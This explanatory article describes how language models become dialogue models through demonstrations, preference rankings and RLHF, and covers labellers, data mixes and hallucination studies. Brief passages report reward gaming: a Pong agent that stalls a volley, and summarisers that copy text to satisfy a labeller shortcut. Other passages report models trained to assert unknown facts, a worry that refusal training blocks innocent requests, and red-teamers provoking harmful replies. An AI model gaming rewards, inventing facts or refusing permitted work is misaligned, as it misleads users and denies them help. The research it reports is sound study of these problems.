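# Training dialogue models from human demonstrations and preference rankings, and extending the method to code

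## The three stages that turn a text predictor into a dialogue model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, much of it web pages, after which it can continue almost any passage a person types. A dialogue model such as ChatGPT answers the person instead. Developers turn a text predictor into a dialogue model in three further stages. First, they train it to imitate answers that people wrote. Second, they train another model on people's rankings of answers, so that it can score any answer. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The second and third stages are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most later developers started from the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

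### What a text predictor does with a question

A model handles text as tokens, pieces that may be a whole short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Given "The capital of France is", such a model puts a probability on every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

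p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training compares each prediction with the token that came next in the document. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. If the next token is "Paris", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the average loss. A model with only this training is called a base model.

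That loss is computed the same way for a question as for any other string of words. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany, and then about Italy. This is a sensible prediction, since a web page with one such question is quite likely to be a quiz. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports a similar example from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce more requests of the same form, about climate change or the Big Bang. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Leike's explanation that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

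Lambert also gives a real example, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later stages of training, also names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

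Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A user can partly work around this without any training by typing several questions with their answers before the real question, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller and more specific dataset, makes the bare question enough because it changes the model's probabilities rather than just its input.

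Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds to a model and how much it only brings out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. Lambert partly agrees, but thinks this view fits light training better than the heavy training now common at leading companies. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and Lambert expects the compute used in these later stages to keep growing.

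### Policy and reward

What follows uses two terms from reinforcement learning, reward and policy. Lambert introduces them with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. At each step it measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action, such as "heater on below 70". At first the policy is random and the temperature swings, but over many trials the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to reward.

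For a language model, the policy is the model itself: given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reward is usually a single number for the finished answer, with nothing for the individual tokens along the way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, state the basic goal as finding the policy π that maximises

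E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from a set of prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

The policy generates an answer y to a prompt x, the pair is scored, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average score.

The thermostat can start from random behaviour, but in practice a language model can't. GPT-2's vocabulary allows roughly 10¹¹³ different continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used in some of their experiments, and almost all of them are gibberish whose rewards would give the model nothing useful to learn from. The policy therefore starts as a model that already writes fluently. Determining the reward is a harder problem. The thermostat's reward can be calculated from a thermometer reading, but nobody has a formula for how well a piece of text explains the moon landing to a six-year-old.

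### Demonstrations, rankings and scores

Training therefore begins with paid labellers, who write the answer they would want to see to each prompt. For the moon-landing request, that would be a few plain sentences about astronauts. Developers then continue the base model's next-token training on these demonstrations. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the SFT model, which responds to a request with an answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

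Liu and colleagues give two reasons not to simply collect more demonstrations. Good ones are expensive, and no single "correct" text captures qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So in the ranking stage, the SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. Developers then replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, and use the rankings to train this reward model to give the preferred answer a higher number than the rejected one. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts.

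Training uses a reward model because people can't judge answers fast enough. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to judge step by step. A reward model can score any number of answers that nobody has read.

In the reinforcement stage, the SFT model becomes the policy. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm, such as the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used for InstructGPT, then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. A KL penalty is subtracted from the score and grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. This stage requires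 the SFT model, the reward model and a further set of prompts without human labels, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The final policy is the model that people use.

Developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement stages with fresh data. The reward model learned from the old policy's answers, so its scores become less trustworthy once the policy has changed. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. A program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two ways of collecting data on summaries of Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of writing style, fresh data made no real difference. Ouyang and colleagues describe the loop as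 continuous, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models and only some from policies trained with PPO.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The method started with simulated robotics and Atari games, not language. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train programs on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a reward for it. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program showed substantial learning on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known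 result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. 5,000 human choices were enough to train it to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 choices, and the resulting models were what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so,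 the models had learned to satisfy that shortcut as well as the labellers' preferences.

Their recipe went straight from the pretrained model to human choices, with no demonstrations of the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put supervised training first, which essentially established the later three-stage method. They trained on Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

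InstructGPT extended the same procedure from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. OpenAI made the models the default on its paid API in January 2022, citing labellers' preference for them over a far larger GPT-3, and the paper is dated March. These were still not quite dialogue models, since Ouyang and colleagues classed only 8.4% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data as chat, compared with 45.6% as requests to generate text.

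ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) reports using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting the data differently. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help with the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. To collect rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. ChatGPT also started from a newer generation of text predictor, a model in the GPT-3.5 series, and the launch statement doesn't give enough information to tell how much of ChatGPT's quality came from that model and how much from the new data.

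### Human rankings in 2026

Human rankings are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. One is automatic checks, mostly on mathematics and code. The other is rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria; another language model judges a response on each criterion, and the results are combined into a score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic check is available. Lambert, whose subject is RLHF, calls it "just one piece of post-training", which means everything done to a model after pretraining. The demonstrations have changed too. The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for Tülu 3 in 2024. Its post-training began with about a million examples, most of them written by other models, then used about a million preference pairs, and finished with a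 small run of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems. Several recipes from 2026 train a separate specialist model for each area, then teach a single model to match them all. Kimi K3 has nine specialists.

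## Learning from human demonstrations

InstructGPT's supervised stage used 12,725 demonstrations. Contractors wrote all the answers and 11,295 of the prompts, and the other 1,430 prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI had little choice at first but to rely mostly on contractors' prompts, even though the product was aimed at customers.

### Getting the first prompts

Ouyang and colleagues explain that customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Instead, they typed the start of a document and let the model continue it. One illustrative prompt reads "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." OpenAI needed instructions to train a model to follow them, but customers had little reason to send any until such a model existed. OpenAI's labellers therefore wrote three kinds of prompt themselves.

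For plain prompts, labellers made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several solved cases, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" with some tweets and the answers "Positive" or "Negative". Five solved cases yield five training examples, each with a different case to answer and the other four as context. For user-based prompts, OpenAI used applications to its API waiting list, in which applicants had described what they wanted the API for. One labeller rewrote the applications as vague tasks to hide who had sent them, and labellers then wrote prompts to fit those tasks.

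OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could type instructions into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts as training data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and prompts containing personal information, and took at most about 200 prompts from each organisation.

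InstructGPT's supervised stage relied mostly on short demonstrations, with answers of a sentence or two. The median answer was 18 tokens long for labellers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The labellers' median is probably so low because many few-shot tasks need only a word or a phrase.

### Turning a conversation into training text

A language model takes a single string of tokens as input, so a conversation has to be written as one string. The chat prompts in InstructGPT's data did this with ordinary text. One example opens with a sentence describing a helpful, friendly assistant, then starts each turn with "Human:" or "AI:". The human says hello, the assistant introduces itself, and the human asks to cancel a subscription. The string ends with the assistant's label, and the demonstration is the reply a good assistant would write next.

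The same idea extends to software tools. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a string with more kinds of speaker. A system prompt lists the available tools, the assistant's turn can contain a call to one, and the result comes back in an "environment" turn. Special tokens added to the vocabulary mark where these parts begin and end.

### The loss on an answer

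Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the answer. In that notation the SFT loss for one demonstration is

L = −(1/m) · Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), with j running from 1 to m

This is the pretraining loss averaged over the answer alone. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, so the loss is their average, about 0.34.

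The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. Developers call this masking the prompt. The model still reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. Masking matters when prompts are long. InstructGPT's labeller-written prompts average 437 tokens and their demonstrations 38, so without masking, more than 90% of the terms in the loss would come from prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. They used a dropout rate of 0.2, which makes memorisation harder by setting a random fifth of certain values inside the network to zero at each step. The validation loss, measured on held-out demonstrations, began to worsen after one epoch, which is normally the signal to stop. But labellers' ratings of the answers and the reward model's scores kept improving with further training. The researchers used the reward model's score to choose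 which saved version of the model to keep because they found that it predicted human preferences better than the validation loss did.

A plausible explanation is that the validation loss measures how well the model predicts one person's exact words. Suppose a held-out answer about the moon landing begins with "Astronauts", and further training lowers the model's probability for that word from 0.1 to 0.001 by shifting probability to "People". The loss on that token rises by 4.6, yet an answer that begins with "People" may be just as good. Repeated passes tend to concentrate the model's probability on its likeliest phrasing, which raises the loss sharply when the held-out answer is worded differently.

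OpenAI trained the models that went on to reinforcement learning more lightly at this stage, using two epochs of demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The SFT model it compared with InstructGPT was therefore not exactly InstructGPT's starting point. Olmo 3's developers also trained for two epochs. They picked the best versions by benchmark scores and by testing questions by hand, then merged two that had been trained at different learning rates.

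### From a thousand examples to two million

In 2023 the LIMA project fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and argued that small datasets can be enough, because a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and needs fine-tuning mainly to learn the form of a good answer. Versions of this view spread widely. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the style of its dataset, not the facts in it.

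*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the view is about right for facts but too pessimistic about skills. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, on two datasets. One held 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and the other was the Tülu 3 set, which is hundreds of times larger. The larger set raised the share of prompts on which the model obeyed explicit, checkable instructions from 57.5% to 71.7%. It did not improve accuracy in short biographies, where the evidence supported 36.0% of the claims after training on the small set and 34.4% after training on the large one. The two sets also differ in who wrote the answers, so size may not fully explain the results.

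Recent open training recipes use large datasets. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, was trained on about 2.27 million examples at this stage. Just over 70% of them concern mathematics, science or code. The dataset has far fewer distinct prompts than examples, because the main mathematics set repeats each prompt 16 times with different answers.

People wrote very little of this data. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, supplied most of the answers. People contributed some of the prompts, including about 83,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another 6,800 came from OpenAssistant. Volunteers had answered those prompts years earlier, but the developers had DeepSeek R1 write new answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without the long reasoning, they replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1.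 In 200,000 of its tool-use examples, language models wrote the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's reply. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses synthetic instructions in pretraining as well. It turns real user queries into templates that can produce enough instructions to replace ordinary documents.

With this much data, the mix matters more than the number of examples. Olmo 3's developers started from a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more of one kind at a time. In the experiments for the Instruct model, adding WildChat conversations raised the score on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges which of two answers is better, from 5.8 to 19.2. Scores on competition mathematics rose from 6.6 to 6.9, those on graduate-level science questions fell from 25.2 to 23.7, and those on coding stayed at 23.2. The model had become far better at producing answers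 that win these comparisons, with almost no change in its ability to solve problems. Holding a conversation well is also a skill, so calling the gain "style" slightly understates it. But judged comparisons alone would have given a badly inflated estimate of the improvement.

### Facts the model does not know

A demonstration shows how to answer, but it usually also contains facts. If the base model never learned those facts, training still pushes it to state them. By 2023, John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and several others had suggested that this teaches a model to make things up.

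In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of example questions. Each time, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 16 more. They classed a fact as unknown if no answer was right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right every time. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of fact and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

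When training was stopped at its best point, the harm was small. The model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5%, and the one trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5%. After 50 epochs, the first had dropped to 25.8%, while the second had barely changed, at 40.0%. By then, the model trained on unknown facts correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of it.

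The experiment showed the damage but did not establish its cause. The model might have learned to guess, or the new facts might have interfered with the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the result on newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed level.

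They then invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model knew nothing about either kind, so it should have picked up a habit of guessing equally from both. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes lowered it by 0 to 4. In a smaller test with four levels of resemblance to real names, the loss rose with each level, from 2.1 points to 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a network stores similar names in overlapping ways, so that learning Bergadena's location disturbs what it has stored about Milan.

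Adding a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the same model, much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The evidence for interference is strong, but it concerns facts that the model once knew. For facts the model had never known, Becker and colleagues found something closer to a habit of guessing. They had a second model split human-written answers from OpenAssistant into single claims and write five questions about each factual claim, to check whether the base model could recall it. The base model failed the check on about a fifth of the factual claims, so ordinary demonstrations contain many facts that a small model doesn't know.

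The researchers then built three versions of the dataset, each with the same prompts and with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in the share of the answers' factual claims that were known. The researchers asked the model trained on each version for biographies of 500 people and used an automatic checker to compare the claims with Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals out of 500 |
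|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 times and another 4 times. In the first version of the data, the model saw answers where it had the knowledge and refusals where it lacked it, so there was a pattern to learn. In the other two, many answers asserted things the model didn't know. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a fine-tuned model responds to questions beyond its knowledge by imitating the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions.

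The cautious model was more reliable but stated far fewer true facts. A related model, trained on the researchers' full set of rewritten answers, refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing that hardly depended on facts. The three-way comparison used one base model and one dataset, and the answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer. Becker and colleagues also tried having the base model write its own demonstrations. With these, 34.0% of the biography claims were supported, slightly fewer than with the human answers, presumably because the training data included the model's own errors.

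### What imitation leaves out

Imitation would still have other limits if the facts were better. The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces the same answers as its writers in the same proportions, including their mistakes. Labellers also can't demonstrate solutions to problems they can't solve. Selecting the better answers helps somewhat, but only within what a writer is able to produce. For many coding prompts, Olmo 3's developers sampled up to 16 answers from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests, so the examples were better than that model's average work.

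Mistakes can also build up in long answers, because the model continues from its own words in use, whereas in supervised training it always predicts the next token after words from the demonstration. If each token had a 1% chance of a mistake that ruined everything after it, a 20-token answer would avoid such a mistake 82% of the time, a 100-token answer 37%, and a 500-token answer less than 1%. Real models do better because they can recover from some mistakes, but a flawless demonstration contains no recovery to imitate. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch between training and use because the model trains on answers it has written itself.

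The SFT loss also cannot mark an answer as bad. If the demonstrated answer is "Paris" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 is on "Lyon" or on the first word of another correct answer. Training lowers that remaining probability in either case.

After the supervised stage, Olmo 3's developers found that training Olmo 3 Think to imitate more answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made it worse. Qwen3 32B's answers still helped when the developers paired each one with a worse answer to the same prompt, from a version about a fiftieth of its size, and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two. The 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose from 70.1 to 72.7.

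## How people rank model answers

For InstructGPT, people read four to nine answers to a prompt and ranked them. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, the larger model's answer counted as the better one, so nobody had to read the answers to compare them.

### Scoring, flagging, then ranking

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to first work out what the prompt's writer wanted, because some prompts contained no instruction, only examples or the start of a text. Labellers skipped a task if it was very unclear.

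The labeller then scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Some asked whether the answer attempted the wrong task, made up facts, or ignored a limit such as "two paragraphs or less". Others covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected group, and opinions. OpenAI had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to speculate about how someone would later use the text.

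In the last step, the labeller saw all the answers together, for instance five summaries of a news article about parrots, and ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, then left the tied pairs out of the reward model's training. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ranking all the answers at once is much quicker than comparing them two at a time.

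The customer who wrote the prompt took no part in the ranking. Labellers couldn't see where an answer would appear, and they could misunderstand what the customer meant.

### Choosing during a conversation

Anthropic's labellers wrote the prompts themselves, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A labeller typed a message, read two answers and chose between them on an eight-point scale, which ran from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other and had no midpoint. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic asked labellers to use the weakest settings when two answers were equally good or bad. It discarded those choices and counted all the others equally, however strong the preference.

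In a second task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of two replies. This let them explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but the conversations got worse as they went on, and the data contained few examples of a model recovering well. Bai and colleagues came to think this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have people choose the better answer.

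A worker who wrote the request knows what it meant and doesn't have to guess, as workers do in OpenAI's method. But that worker may also favor an answer because it agrees with what they just said. Lambert credits John Schulman with asking whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. Separating the two roles makes live conversation impractical, because the writer has to wait for someone else to choose an answer before sending the next message.

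### Why developers train on comparisons

People who score answers have to keep the same standard throughout. Someone who gives one answer a 5 in the morning has to remember in the afternoon what a 5 looked like, whereas a comparison requires only the two answers on the screen. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this argument for dialogue. People also use scales differently. When annotators judged the beauty of images for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one gave an average score of 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of each person's scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The annotators agreed more when they compared images. Each person's ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's, versus 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings from scores.

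Other kinds of material give similar results. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found higher agreement for comparisons than for direct ratings of captions. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) had people pick the most and least positive of four words or phrases. Two halves of the data correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings. The method matched the ratings' reliability with 30% as many annotations.

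Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same language model answers and found that the two disagreed on 58% of pairs. That figure includes pairs with equal scores but a clear preference in the comparison, so outright reversals were rarer. The disputed answers also tended to be close in quality. The format partly changed what people valued. They gave higher scores to answers packed with information, but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

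The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. Some of a method's apparent advantage can therefore come from testing it in the same format as its training data.

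Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another, or whether either is good. Lambert points out that every answer to a prompt may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is only the least bad.

### Why the answers should come from the current model

Old rankings become a poor guide once the policy has changed, as Christiano and colleagues found with Pong. The rankings cover only differences that labellers saw. For example, if an early model's explanations of the moon landing were either rambling or clear, the rankings are almost no help in choosing between two later explanations that are both clear when one has a wrong date.

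Bai and colleagues gave their workers newly trained models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 more comparisons. Workers clearly preferred the resulting models, but the workers had probably improved too, which complicates the result. The reward model also predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high scores.

Lambert calls the need for fresh answers important but poorly documented. This need also makes the data awkward to buy. In Lambert's example, a supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks under a contract of about $500,000. The developer has to use each batch quickly and discard more data from the early batches because of quality problems. Human demonstrations are easier to schedule because they don't have to match what the current model writes.

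### Helpfulness against truth and harm

OpenAI asked labellers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. Truthfulness included correcting false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer was supposed to say that she hadn't, rather than call the matter unclear.

These aims conflict, so Ouyang and colleagues wrote rules for the trade-offs. For most tasks in the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness. A labeller could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week in Norway. One answer is thorough but names Bergen as the capital, and the other is accurate but lists only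 three items. Under these rules, the thorough answer ranks higher. Even a slight error would count for more if the question were about the dose of a medicine. When two answers were equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labellers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt an end user. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

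While labelling the *training* data, however, labellers had put helpfulness first. Putting truthfulness and harmlessness first would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, and OpenAI left those decisions for later. Acceptable risk varies between applications, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones the evaluators applied. If a customer wanted a persuasive article and one draft contained invented statistics, a labeller could reasonably rank that draft first for training and last for evaluation. Because of this mismatch, the evaluation is a stricter test than usual, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't have fixed some of the failures it exposed.

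### Who the InstructGPT labellers were

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. To screen candidates, it asked them to flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. It compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' and aimed for about 75% agreement. It also aimed for an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. It said it couldn't legally select contractors by demographic group.

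Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The survey gives only a rough picture of the team, since 22% is about four people.

Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a held-out group, who were not screened and produced no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore can't be the main reason for the agreement. Researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed about 73% of the time, so the contractors were about as consistent as experts on a narrower task.

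Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If p is the chance that a labeller picks the answer most labellers would prefer, and two labellers choose independently, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Ignoring ties, 72.6% agreement implies a p of about 0.84, so on this simple model roughly one label in six goes against the common view. In practice, some pairs are easy and others are almost equally likely to be ranked either way, so the errors aren't spread evenly.

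Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They had given lighter instructions and mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. They had also chosen workers for writing interesting conversations well, rather than for agreeing with the researchers. More recently, three raters compared replies in conversations about dementia care for *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026). Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sensible people could easily want different replies on this subject.

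### Labelling ChatGPT's answers in 2026

OpenAI still pays people to judge answers to real prompts. Cox obtained leaked instructions and saw users' prompts for 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). Hundreds of contractors work on Project Lily. Each reads a ChatGPT user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what they think the user wants, then rates and critiques several replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also try to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human.

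The steps closely resemble those of 2022, but contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's past requests and, occasionally, where the user lives. This makes intent easier to infer but reduces users' privacy. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversation secret. OpenAI told Cox that it first filters conversations to remove personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Contractors don't see usernames and are supposed to report any personal information they find. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

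*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Contractors must not use AI in their work, and some have lost their jobs for doing so. One said this happens "all the time", and another shared what they presented as their own termination letter. Other contractors check the work for signs of AI, such as repeated words or suspiciously fast completion. OpenAI bars these reviewers from using AI detectors, which it considers unreliable, and from telling colleagues what made them suspicious.

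Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it strictly prohibits using language models on its projects and immediately removes anyone it catches. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, and a simple calculation mostly supports this. If ordinary labellers pick the commonly preferred answer 84% of the time, and one in a hundred labellers always picks the other answer, the overall rate falls only to about 83%. But the work is often spread very unevenly. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's comparisons. A saboteur among them, or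 one who handled most of the prompts in a less common language, could do real damage.

Covert use of AI is probably the more serious problem, because it can push many labels in the same direction and is hard to detect from the choices alone. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's choice matched the majority choice of three people on 60.5% of comparisons, and a fourth person's choice matched it on 62.7%. A contractor who copied the model's choices would therefore look almost as reliable as an honest one.

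### What raters tend to favour

Collecting thousands of comparisons partly cancels out raters' random errors, but not the tastes they share. The best known of these is a preference for longer answers, and length explained part of the feedback-trained models' advantage in the summarisation experiments of 2020. That advantage wasn't all bias, because longer summaries can contain more useful information. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding. Raters' preference for length seems to depend heavily on the task and on how much answers can differ in length.

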